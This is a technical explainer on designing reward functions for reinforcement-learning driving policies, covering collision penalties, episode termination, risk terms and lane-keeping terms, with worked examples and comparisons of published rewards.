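# Reward design for reinforcement-learning driving policies: collisions, lane keeping, speed and comfort

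## How a reward function trains a driving policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In automated driving, the program is a *policy*, a learned rule, nearly always a neural network, that maps the car's observations to steering and acceleration. The formula is the *reward function*, which produces a number at every time step of training. When a policy is trained from scratch, the reward function is the only definition of good driving used in its training.

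A car should avoid collisions, keep to its lane, arrive in reasonable time and give its passengers a smooth ride, but these goals conflict. Most designers write a *reward term* for each goal, multiply each term by a *weight* that sets how much it counts, and add the results into a *weighted sum*. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They argue, following Knox and colleagues, that researchers give the design of these functions too little attention. This matters because training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour increases the sum. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores highly through behaviour its designer did not want.

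### The training loop

Nearly all of this training happens in simulation, since a policy starts out driving more or less at random. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a typical set-up, built on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 s, and at each step the policy receives an *observation*, which consists of the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road, and the car's own speed, distance from the lane centre and next points on its route. The policy then outputs an *action*, which combines one of 13 steering angles with one of seven accelerations. The simulator moves every vehicle, calculates the reward and supplies the next observation. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) shows the basic cycle of observing, acting and stepping in four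 lines of code.

An *episode* is one training drive, which ends when the car reaches its goal, runs out of time or triggers a terminating event. In Tartu, episodes last 20, 30 or 40 seconds. The choice of terminating events is part of the reward design, because a car collects nothing more once its episode ends. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator. Its tables list 58 that end the episode at a collision and 11 that end it when the car has stood still for too long.

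### An example reward

Published rewards often have eight or ten terms, which makes their arithmetic hard to follow. A small invented one is easier; call it the *example reward*. A car has a trip of 1 km to make at a target speed of 10 m/s, and the simulator runs in steps of 0.1 s. Each step pays

reward = 0.1 × min(v/10, 1) − 0.02 × d − 0.01 × (j/2)²

where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the lateral offset, the distance in metres between the car and the centre of its lane. The letter j stands for *jerk*, the rate of change of acceleration in metres per second cubed, which passengers feel as a jolt. A collision costs 20 and ends the episode. The "min" caps the first term, so a step at 15 m/s pays no more than a step at 10.

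Suppose a competent policy holds 10 m/s, strays 0.25 m from the lane centre on average, and drives smoothly enough that (j/2)² averages 0.5, which corresponds to a typical jerk of about 1.4 m/s³. At each step, the speed term adds 0.1 and the offset and jerk terms subtract 0.005 each, leaving a reward of 0.09. At 10 m/s the kilometre takes 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so the total reward for the completed trip is 90. A car parked on the centre line receives 0 at every step.

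### Return and discounting

Training tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a drive, and not the reward of any single step. This is what lets a policy brake now, at some cost in speed, to avoid a crash two seconds later. Almost every algorithm also applies a *discount factor*, written γ, a number just below 1 by which it scales down each later step's reward:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

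With γ = 0.99 per step of 0.1 s, a reward one second ahead counts at 90% of its value, a reward ten seconds ahead at 37%, and a reward thirty seconds ahead at 5%. A constant reward r received at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ), so driving forever at 0.09 per step is worth 0.09/0.01 = 9. The finite trip, which earned 90 by plain addition, is also worth 9 when discounted from its start, because rewards after the first minute count for almost nothing.

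These are ordinary settings. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses the same 0.1 s step and discount factor of 0.99, and *Apollo World* (2026) also uses 0.99. How far ahead the policy looks in seconds depends on both the factor and the step length. With one-second steps, a factor of 0.99 would extend the policy's effective horizon from about ten seconds to about a hundred.

If the simulator stops at a time limit of 30 seconds and counts nothing beyond it, training takes no account of where the car would be at second 31. Sisask and colleagues therefore add, at the cut-off, an estimate of the return from the rest of the drive. The estimate comes from a second output of the network, the *critic*, which the training algorithm needs anyway.

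### What PPO does with the rewards

Sisask and colleagues train their policies with *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, as do the developers of several other recent driving systems. The algorithm lets the current policy drive for a while, records every step, and asks of each action whether it turned out better or worse than the critic expected. In its simplest form this difference, the *advantage*, is

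advantage = reward + γ × (critic's value of the next state) − (critic's value of the present state).

Under the example reward, a well-trained critic assigns steady driving a value of 9. An ordinary step then has an advantage of 0.09 + 0.99 × 9 − 9 = 0, and PPO leaves the action as likely as before. If the car jolts with a jerk of 4 m/s³, the jerk term subtracts 0.04 instead of the usual 0.005, the advantage drops to −0.035, and PPO makes that action slightly less likely in similar situations. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of an action has shifted by a set fraction, typically 10% or 20% according to Delavari and colleagues, shifting it further in the same direction does not improve PPO's objective. Practical implementations combine advantages over many steps, so that a reward or penalty also affects actions taken well before it.

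Because these corrections are so small, training requires a lot of driving. According to *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), PPO works well with billions of samples. One of the two Tartu models trained on 57 years of simulated driving, about 18 billion steps, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Over that much driving, a policy has many chances to stumble on a loophole in the reward.

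### Simulators and their scores

CARLA is an open-source simulator with photorealistic towns, simulated sensors and detailed vehicle physics. Its public leaderboard ranks entries by *driving score*. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the score for a route as *route completion*, the percentage of the route the car has driven, multiplied by an infraction factor:

factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

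The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or about 59.

This formula took effect in March 2025. The earlier factor fell exponentially as infractions accumulated, and the CARLA team found that entrants were raising their scores by stopping partway through the route to avoid further infractions. Under the current formula, a car that commits infractions at a constant rate per kilometre always scores higher by driving on. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

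Policies that drive very differently can get similar driving scores. On one set of CARLA routes, the two models of Sisask and colleagues completed 56% and 84% of the distance but scored 30 and 29, because the one that got further also committed more infractions. Gigaflow, the system they were trying to reproduce, scored 93. All three were trained through *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles in the simulation.

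nuPlan works from recorded traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, collected 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities and built a simulator in which a planner can depart from what the human driver did. Four measures act as multipliers on the score: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. A severe failure on any of them brings the score for that scenario to zero. The multipliers apply to a weighted average of *time to collision* (the seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present motion), progress, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. *nuPlan-R* (2025) keeps this score but adds the share of scenarios in which every core measure exceeds 0.5, since a good average can conceal one bad component.

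Waymax, from the robotaxi company Waymo, also starts from recorded scenes, and it measures collisions, departures from the road and progress separately. PufferDrive is fast because it leaves out realistic images and simulates traffic as simple objects on a map. Cornelisse and colleagues report 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, which at 0.1 s per step is more than eight hours of simulated driving every second.

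These scores grade whole drives, whereas a reward function grades single steps during training, so a policy can do well by one and badly by the other. For example, *CaRL* (2025) used a simple reward that worked on both CARLA and nuPlan, but to get the best nuPlan score, its developers trained another model on twice as many samples, with the reward changed to match nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 weighting.

### Where such rewards are in use

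*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as widely used in simulation and increasingly used in vehicles on real roads. The simplest case is a planner that receives object positions from a separate perception system. The Tartu policies work this way, and their developers intend to run them on a real car in the city.

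Policies that drive from camera images are harder to train, because rendering realistic images for billions of steps takes too much computation. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on flat-coloured drawings of what the cameras would show. After 5 million hours of simulated driving, it freezes the part of the network that drives and fits a new image encoder in front of it, using 25 hours of reconstructed camera views. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher on object positions with a weighted-sum reward and PPO, then has a camera-based student copy the teacher's driving. The student never receives a reward, but flaws in the teacher's reward can still affect it through the driving it copies.

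Several companies now train driving policies inside *world models*, networks that generate the camera images a car would see after each of its actions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes PPO training in a world model, where the reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress, drivable area, time to collision, collisions, off-road driving and comfort. On 1,000 test scenes, the resulting policy collided in 0.4% of cases, against 1.2% for the better of two comparison policies, and made almost the same progress (84.5% against 84.7%). Although a network generates the images, the reward still depends on a map and the positions of obstacles. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports only that internal road testers noticed better driving after such training, and gives no figures. Ready-made rewards are also becoming more common. NVIDIA's training kit AlpaGym includes default reward functions, according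 to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, so a team can start training without writing its own.

### Common terms, and the difference between outcomes and shaping

The review by Delavari and colleagues gives the best count of the terms designers put into reward functions. The table shows how many CARLA studies the review lists under each main term.

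| Reward term | What it rewards or penalises | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact with a vehicle, pedestrian or object | 72 |
| Speed control | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Lane deviation | Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading | Pointing along the lane | 31 |
| Goal | Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Steering cost | Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Travel | Distance covered towards the goal | 14 |
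| Jerk | Rapid changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |

Comfort is poorly covered. Penalties on steering are fairly common, but only four studies penalise jerk, and Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine publications whose rewards leave comfort out. More than twice as many studies reward speed as reward reaching the goal. These counts show only how often studies use each term, and a common term may still be a poor one.

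Speed is a popular reward term partly because it can be rewarded at every step, whereas reaching the goal is rewarded only once. Yin and colleagues divide the terms of their own reward into two groups. The first covers outcomes, which are reaching the points along the route, colliding, leaving the road and running a red light. The second consists of *shaping rewards*, which encourage behaviour thought to help bring about good outcomes, and covers progress, lane keeping, discomfort and excess speed.

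Discounting shrinks distant rewards, which is why designers use shaping to add small rewards along the way. If the example reward included a bonus of 100 for arrival, 1,000 steps away at the start of the trip, a discount factor of 0.99 per step would reduce the bonus to about 0.004, less than a twentieth of the reward for one ordinary step. A policy that has never arrived gets no signal from the bonus at all. Scale can make up for some of this, and Cornelisse and colleagues hold that PPO can learn even from sparse rewards, given enough simulated experience and an occasional success. The drawback of shaping is that it rewards the policy for intermediate behavior even if the car never arrives.

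In the example reward, the collision penalty applies to an outcome. The speed and lane terms are shaping terms, since staying near the middle of a lane is not the purpose of a trip. Jerk is harder to classify. It is grouped with the shaping terms in ARGUS, but passengers dislike jolts in themselves, even on a trip that ends safely and on time.

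## Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road

The example reward subtracts 20 for a crash, regardless of what the car hits or how fast it is moving. A fixed penalty like this is the simplest form of the collision term, and Abouelazm and colleagues cite twelve publications that use one. They object that it penalizes a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also find the penalty hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 50 for a collision and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) use a collision penalty of 20 and a speed reward of up to 1.5 per step, so a crash cancels the maximum speed reward from about 13 steps. Whether either penalty is large enough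 depends on the other weights, which a later section discusses.

### Grading crashes by severity

Some designers set the penalty according to what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. This term therefore gives the policy no incentive to steer onto an empty verge rather than hit a pedestrian. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, use a weight of 1.7 to penalize hitting the surroundings more than hitting another vehicle. CARLA's driving score penalizes hitting another vehicle more.

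Other rewards base the penalty on the damage done. A simulator can supply this figure, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to calculate for a real crash. Speed is easier to measure. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) sets the collision penalty in Gigaflow at α + 0.1v, where v is the car's own speed in metres per second and α is drawn at random between 0 and 3 for each simulated driver. Sisask and colleagues use C(1 + 0.1v) for their Tartu policies, with C between 0 and 1. The formulas differ for the most reckless drivers, those with α or C at zero. Such a Gigaflow car is still penalised by 1 for a crash at 10 m/s, whereas the Tartu car is not penalised at any speed.

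Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a penalty that grows with the square of speed. The table compares the three forms, each scaled to give a penalty of 20 at 10 m/s.

| Form of penalty | Crash at 1 m/s | Crash at 10 m/s | Crash at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear: 10 × (1 + 0.1v) | 11 | 20 | 30 |
| Squared: 0.199 × (v² + 0.5) | 0.3 | 20 | 80 |

The squared-speed penalty scales with the energy of the impact, but hitting another car at 1 m/s then loses the agent only about as much reward as missing three steps of normal driving, unless the crash also ends the episode.

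A collision penalty that grows with speed rewards braking even when the policy can no longer avoid the crash. Suppose hard braking would cut the impact speed from 10 to 5 m/s, and building up the braking takes three steps at a jerk of 20 m/s³. The jerk term in the example reward subtracts 1 for each of those steps, 3 in all. The linear penalty is 5 smaller at the lower impact speed, so braking increases the return. With a fixed penalty, the only gain from braking is that the crash comes two or three steps later, which reduces the discounted penalty by less than 1 and doesn't make up for the jerk term.

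Designers treat leaving the road either as a kind of crash or as a condition penalised at every step. Gigaflow subtracts a fixed amount between 0 and 3, while the Tartu reward applies its collision formula to road borders too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an older CARLA reward that adds the car's speed in metres per second and subtracts 1 when the car is out of its lane. At 8 m/s, a car outside its lane still receives about 7 per step. With so small a penalty, it is not surprising that their base policy recorded between 12 and 31 lane departures per 100 episodes in three test towns.

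### Detecting collisions and road departures

Gigaflow represents each vehicle as a rectangle. To detect a collision between two vehicles, it traces the lines along which each vehicle's corners moved during the step, relative to the other vehicle, and checks whether any line crosses the other's outline. Checking for overlap only once per step would miss some crashes, because training uses steps of 0.3 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m. Gigaflow does not model the impact.

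To detect road departures, the simulator uses a map that divides each lane into four-sided pieces 1 m long, and tests whether the car's centre and four corners each lie on one of these pieces. A car can pass this test while overhanging the edge of a bend or straddling a traffic island. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore placed extra points just outside the road edge and count the car as off the road if its rectangle covers any of these points.

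As the policies improved, real crashes became so rare that even an extremely rare bug in the collision and off-road checks would account for most of the recorded events. Most of the remaining road departures happened at gaps between pieces of road, some under 1 mm wide, caused by numerical errors in the map files. During training, the simulator now counts any point within 15 cm of the road as on the road. To find the other faults, the team trained many policies to a high standard, watched videos of the collisions and departures, and separated coding errors from bad decisions. Each round of fixes improved both training and benchmark results.

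A false collision distorts the statistics and also imposes a penalty that better driving could not have prevented, so the policy may learn to slow down at that spot or avoid it. Benchmarks have similar faults. Sisask and colleagues found that the boxes CARLA reports around light poles extend over the lane, and the Gigaflow team found a CARLA bug in which a pedestrian struck by another vehicle could later trigger false collisions. Definitions of a collision also vary. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, count a collision as soon as the gap to a vehicle in the same lane shrinks to a minimum safe distance, so their collisions need not involve contact.

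### Collisions that someone else causes

Most of these penalties apply to any collision, whoever caused it. Yet Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their trained policy could have avoided few of its collisions on two benchmarks. In 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the policy had 15 collisions. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians on recorded tracks who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles running traffic lights. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios, the policy had 187 collisions, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

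nuPlan's score counts only at-fault collisions, and a reward can do the same. This spares the policy penalties it could do nothing about, but it also removes any reason to get out of the way of another driver's mistake. The Gigaflow team wanted a defensive driver, so they penalise collisions regardless of blame and train the policy among deliberately bad drivers. Up to 5% of the vehicles sometimes fail to see others, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

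Makantasis and colleagues keep every safety rule switched on for the other cars, so that any collision must be the learner's fault. The drawback is that the learner trains among unusually well-behaved traffic.

### Ending the episode

When a collision ends the episode, the car also loses the reward it would have received by driving on. Under the example reward with a discount factor of 0.99, steady driving has a value of 9, so a crash lowers the return by 20 + 9 = 29. The advantage in PPO reflects the same loss, −20 + 0.99 × 0 − 9 = −29. If the car could drive on after the crash, the return would fall by only 20.

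The forfeited reward is about 5.7 for a car with ten seconds left to drive and zero for a car permanently stuck in a traffic jam. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999, a very long drive earning 0.09 per step would be worth 90, far more than the penalty itself.

The training code has to distinguish a crash from a time limit. Gigaflow and the Tartu system add the critic's estimate at a time limit, but adding it after a crash would restore the 9 that the agent lost by crashing.

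Sisask and colleagues end a car's drive after a collision only if its C is 0.5 or more, reasoning that a real drive ends there too. A driver with a C of 0.1 who hits a car at 10 m/s carries on and loses 0.2, less than the 0.25 reward for one waypoint. They do this deliberately, so that the other cars have careless drivers to cope with. Surmann and colleagues instead add a separate penalty of 5 for termination, and *CaRL*, discussed later among the alternatives to a weighted sum, relies more heavily on termination.

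Termination can also benefit the policy when ordinary steps lose points, because ending the episode stops the losses. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.25 from the example reward at every step to make the car hurry. Steady driving now scores 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 per step, or −16 over a long drive. An immediate crash scores −20, so on an open road the policy still does best by driving.

Waiting behind a stopped lorry incurs a penalty of 0.25 per step, for a discounted total of 25 if the lorry never moves. The penalty for crashing into it is smaller, at 20. Even if the lorry eventually moves, a wait of about six seconds is enough for the total discounted penalty of waiting and then driving on to exceed 20. Tests on open roads would not reveal the problem. Abouelazm and colleagues, citing Knox and colleagues, describe the same failure, in which a car facing a static obstacle may crash into it because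 the accumulated penalty for not making progress outweighs the penalty for the collision.

Published rewards differ in how close they come to making an early crash score better than continuing to drive. The older CARLA reward used by Tang and colleagues subtracts 0.1 per step to discourage standing still, but this adds up to at most 50 over their 500-step episodes, compared with a penalty of 200 for a crash. Gigaflow switches off its small time penalty while the car is stationary. It also limits red lights to ten seconds in training, because a policy that discounts future rewards gives less weight to rewards that come after a long wait.

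Two other rewards can penalise brief slowness or idling as heavily as a collision. Makantasis and colleagues use only penalties, and a car travelling about 6.5 m/s below its desired speed loses as much in each one-second step as it would in a collision. If collisions ended the episode, a car stuck behind slow traffic would score better by crashing. Surmann and colleagues subtract 3.5 for each 0.1 s step of unnecessary idling, so four idle steps lose 14, while a very gentle collision with the surroundings loses 13.5, including the termination penalty. Whether waiting scores worse than crashing therefore depends largely on how reliably the code recognises a necessary stop. Their policy completed 57% of its route on average, so it did not simply learn to crash at once.

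### Early-warning terms

A penalty that applies only on contact treats a near miss the same as passing at a safe distance. It also gives the policy little to learn from once crashes are rare. Many designers therefore add *risk terms*, which penalize the car for being in a dangerous position before any collision occurs.

The simplest penalties depend on distance. Makantasis and colleagues use a penalty that falls exponentially with the car's distance from each vehicle in its lane. It is 1 at the minimum safe distance, 0.37 one metre beyond that and 0.007 five metres beyond. The penalty ignores speed, so a car creeping forward in a queue receives the same penalty as one closing the same gap at 20 m/s.

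*Headway* is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. Time to collision is the same gap divided by the closing speed. If a car follows 10 m behind another and both travel at 10 m/s, its headway is one second, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not shrinking. If the leader slows to 5 m/s while the gap is still 10 m, the time to collision drops to two seconds and the headway stays the same.

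Abouelazm and colleagues report that time to collision is considered a better measure than headway, because a low time to collision nearly always calls for an immediate response and a short headway often does not. The usual penalty applies when time to collision falls below a threshold, and it is either a constant or the inverse of the time remaining. The weakness of time to collision is that it assumes both vehicles will keep their present motion. In one of the tests by Hu and colleagues, a vehicle 10 m ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the two cars had been moving at the same speed, time to collision would have given no warning before the braking began, but headway would have.

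Either measure can penalise normal driving. Suppose the example reward subtracted 0.2 for every step with a headway below 1.5 s. In dense traffic moving at 10 m/s with gaps of 12 m, a car that keeps up receives 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11 per step. If it drops back to open a larger gap, another car may move into it. A parked car receives 0, so the policy does better by not joining the traffic.

A penalty for low time to collision can penalise a good stop at the end of a queue. A car that brakes gently from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², stopping 2 m behind a stationary vehicle, takes five seconds to halt. Its time to collision is under three seconds for 4.6 of those seconds, with a minimum of 1.4 seconds, so a three-second threshold would penalise almost the whole stop.

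The size of the penalty determines how much this matters. Hu and colleagues apply a headway term with a weight of 0.5 to the vehicle in front and another to the vehicle behind. At a headway of 1.8 s on both sides, which corresponds to 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour, the two terms together subtract about 0.17 per step, roughly a ninth of the reward for driving at the speed limit. The rear term is still odd, since it penalizes the car for being tailgated, which the car can escape only by speeding up or changing lane. Tang and colleagues apply a far harsher penalty of 200 whenever the time to collision with a vehicle ahead is below the threshold. A crash carries the same penalty, so two steps below the threshold are penalized twice as much as a crash.

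Surmann and colleagues use a bonus instead of a penalty. The car receives 2.75 for braking when there is an obstacle ahead, so it has to approach an obstacle before it can get the bonus.

### Effects on collision rates

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) provides the most direct comparison, testing a risk-aware reward against versions with some of its terms removed. In the denser traffic, the collision rate was 38.8% with the complete reward, compared with 61.9% and 62.7% for two reduced versions. That is a large improvement, but a policy that crashes in more than a third of its drives is still poor. At half that density, the reduced version that kept more terms had a collision rate of 35.5%, compared with 42.5% for the other, so its extra terms helped in light traffic but made almost no difference in heavy traffic.

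Tang and colleagues added time-to-collision and smoothness terms together and do not report a collision rate. In the training town, their policy reached an average of 200 m of safe driving with the new terms, which the base policy never did because it collided too often. In three unfamiliar towns, lane departures fell to zero and the policy completed more of each episode. But the distance it drove fell from 220 m to 91 m in one town and from 123 m to 50 m in another, and rose in the third. In the two towns where distance fell, the policy must have been driving much more slowly, as expected when the reward penalizes a close approach as heavily as a crash.

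A low risk penalty does not guarantee few crashes either. In the emergency tests by Hu and colleagues, the learned planner incurred a smaller collision penalty than a rule-based planner but a larger risk penalty. It avoided crashes by manoeuvring closer to other vehicles than the headway terms favour.

Gigaflow has no risk term, and its policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Part of the explanation is that a well-trained critic lowers its value estimates before a crash happens. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their critic assigned low values to taking a corner too fast and to standing in the path of a moving vehicle. In the example reward, if the critic estimates a 10% chance of an imminent crash, the value of the situation falls from 9 to about 6, and the action that led there has an advantage of about −3 even if no crash follows. The team also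 discards the roughly 80% of training samples with advantages close to zero, so that rare and dangerous moments make up more of what remains. In a smaller experiment, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA benchmark. The method still depends on scale, since a full training run covers a trillion steps.

There is much less evidence on the effect of the collision penalty's size alone, because these comparisons add or remove whole terms. The Gigaflow team ran one policy with 200 random settings of its 12 reward parameters on nuPlan scenarios, then ranked the parameters by how well they explained the differences between the resulting paths. The collision penalty was not among the top six, which mostly concerned lane position, alignment and comfort. This evidence is indirect because the analysis measured paths, not crash rates, and a Gigaflow car is still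 penalized for its impact speed even when α is zero. Some designers also raise the collision penalty during training, a method discussed later with the choice of weights.

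## Terms for lane keeping

Penalties for leaving the road take effect only at its edge. To influence where the car drives between the edges, designers add terms based on the lateral offset (d in the example reward) and the *heading error*, the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. The example reward has no heading term.

Heading error changes the offset at a rate equal to the car's speed multiplied by the sine of the error. At 10 m/s with an error of 5°, a car on the centreline will be 0.87 m away from it after one second.

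A heading term or an offset term alone misses some lane-keeping errors. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained cars in a rally game and found that a reward based on speed and heading did not stop them sliding along the guard rail. A car scraping along the rail points the same way as the road, so its heading error is zero. An offset term alone misses a car crossing the centreline at an angle, because the car has no offset at that step. This matters less in practice, since the offset grows over the next few steps and lowers the return.

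The simulator takes both measurements from its map. The Gigaflow and Tartu policies also receive them as inputs, but a real car may have no way to measure them. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes both from the policy's inputs but keeps them in the reward, so the policy has to estimate from camera images how well centred the car is.

### The shape of the penalty

Published lane terms differ mainly in how the penalty grows with the offset. The penalty's slope, or pull towards the centre, is the extra reward per step for being one metre closer. The table gives the pull for four penalty shapes, each with the example reward's weight of 0.02.

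| Penalty per step | Pull at 0.1 m | Pull at 0.6 m | Pull at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: 0.02 × d | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Squared: 0.02 × d² | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Exponential: 0.02 × (1 − exp(−1.5d²)) | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Flat up to 0.5 m, then 0.02 × (d − 0.5) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The absolute penalty grows at a constant rate with the car's offset from the lane centre, so correcting the last few centimetres earns as much per centimetre as correcting a large offset. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this penalty but divides the offset by the lane width, so that being half a metre off centre is penalised more in a narrow lane. The squared penalty is very small for slight offsets and rises more and more steeply as the car moves away from the centre.

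The exponential shape comes from *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which gives the car a reward of exp(−1.5d²). The reward curve is steepest at an offset of about 0.6 m and nearly flat by 1.5 m. A car that has strayed that far gets little guidance back, but it can never lose more than the full value of the term by making a deliberate detour.

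A tolerance band leaves small deviations unpenalised. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to the heading angle and adds a separate penalty for driving close to the lane boundary. Designers also combine reward shapes. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) uses a reward that falls linearly with the offset, measured in image pixels, and adds a harsher penalty for large offsets.

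Jaritz and colleagues tested three ways of penalising the offset on one track. Their main reward was v × (cos α − d), where α is the heading error and d is the offset. One variant penalised the offset only beyond the edge of the road, and another used a smooth S-shaped curve that rises around the edge. All three led to far fewer impacts than the reward without an offset, but the first variant, which has a flat region, did worst. They suggest that a partly constant function suits gradient descent less well. But their algorithm never takes the gradient of the reward, so a likelier reason is that every position in the flat region scored the same and the car learned nothing about its position until it was nearly off the road.

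The sign of the term also matters. A car parked in the middle of the lane still earns a reward for being centred, while a pure penalty makes every step of imperfect driving a loss. The 2026 study *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* first trained a model car with a centring penalty and no reward for speed. Leaving the track incurred a penalty of 10 and ended the episode, and the policy learned to crash as quickly as possible because that stopped the centring penalties. Adding a speed reward fixed this and also removed the other easy solution, which was to reach the middle of the lane and stop.

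### Gigaflow's lane terms

Gigaflow uses nearly the absolute shape for offset and a very lopsided one for heading. At each step, the lane-centre term adds

−w × Δt × (e − 0.05 × exp(0.5 − e)), with e = |offset − bias|

where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and e is the distance in metres from the driver's preferred line. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw the weight w between 0.00025 and 0.0075 for each simulated driver, and the bias between −0.5 and 0.5 m. The exponential part makes the term slightly positive within about 8 cm of the preferred line and strengthens the pull there by 8%. The first e counts only while the heading error is below 60°, which spares a car that is turning across the lane.

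The alignment term adds

u × Δt × (min(cos θ, 0) + k × min(v cos θ, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − |θ|/90°))

where θ is the heading error, u lies between 0.00025 and 0.025, and k between 0 and 1. For a car pointing within 90° of the lane direction, both "min" parts are zero and only the last part remains, worth 0.0025 at perfect alignment and nothing at a right angle. Driving the wrong way at 10 m/s with k = 1 gives about −11, more than 4,000 times as much. The term therefore does little to keep a car parallel to its lane and a great deal to stop it driving against traffic. Drivers with a low u will make a U-turn to reach a goal behind them.

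Sisask and colleagues use almost the same formulas for Tartu, with a bias of up to 0.3 m either way and no speed-dependent part in the alignment term. They also switch off the whole lane-centre term above 60°. Their cars struggled to stay aligned at first because the simulator's default actions included only sharp steering angles, a problem unrelated to the reward. Replacing some of these angles with gentler ones gave the policy finer control.

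The bias is meant to vary the traffic so that the policy meets drivers who keep left or right of the centreline. It works as intended in Tartu, where the cars' offsets cluster closely around their biases, except near 0.3 m, probably because road edges leave no room on the right. In Gigaflow, the bias explained more of the variation between driven paths than any other reward parameter. It also affected lane choice, as drivers with a bias to the right picked the left lane, which kept them further from the road boundary.

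A policy can still position the car badly when the centring weight is strong. Sisask and colleagues ran their benchmarks with the lane weights at their maximum and the bias at zero, then examined 56 failures on Waymax. In 18% of these, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car steered away from the edge too sharply and hit it with its rear end.

### Rewarding a habit

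Like speed rewards, lane terms apply at every step, which is most useful early in training. At that stage the car soon leaves the road, and the penalty for leaving doesn't show which of the last twenty steering actions caused it. With an offset term, an action that takes the car 10 cm further from the lane center lowers the next reward by 0.002 in the example, and an action that brings the car back raises the reward. Jaritz and colleagues report that their cars quickly learned to stay in the middle of the track.

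In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and were confident that 13 used shaping rewards, including four that penalise distance from the lane centre. They object that such terms reward a habit of good driving, whereas a reward should measure outcomes and leave the policy to learn how to achieve them. They call a shaping reward safe if adding it does not change which policies are best. None of the eight papers with shaping that they examined most closely discussed any guarantee that its shaping was safe.

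Some lane terms are easier to defend. Where the law requires drivers to keep right unless overtaking, a reward for being in the right-hand lane measures compliance with that law. Knox and colleagues also consider a steering module that is commanded from elsewhere to drive in a particular lane. Staying in that lane is then the module's task, but they point out that the command does not require it to stay exactly in the middle.

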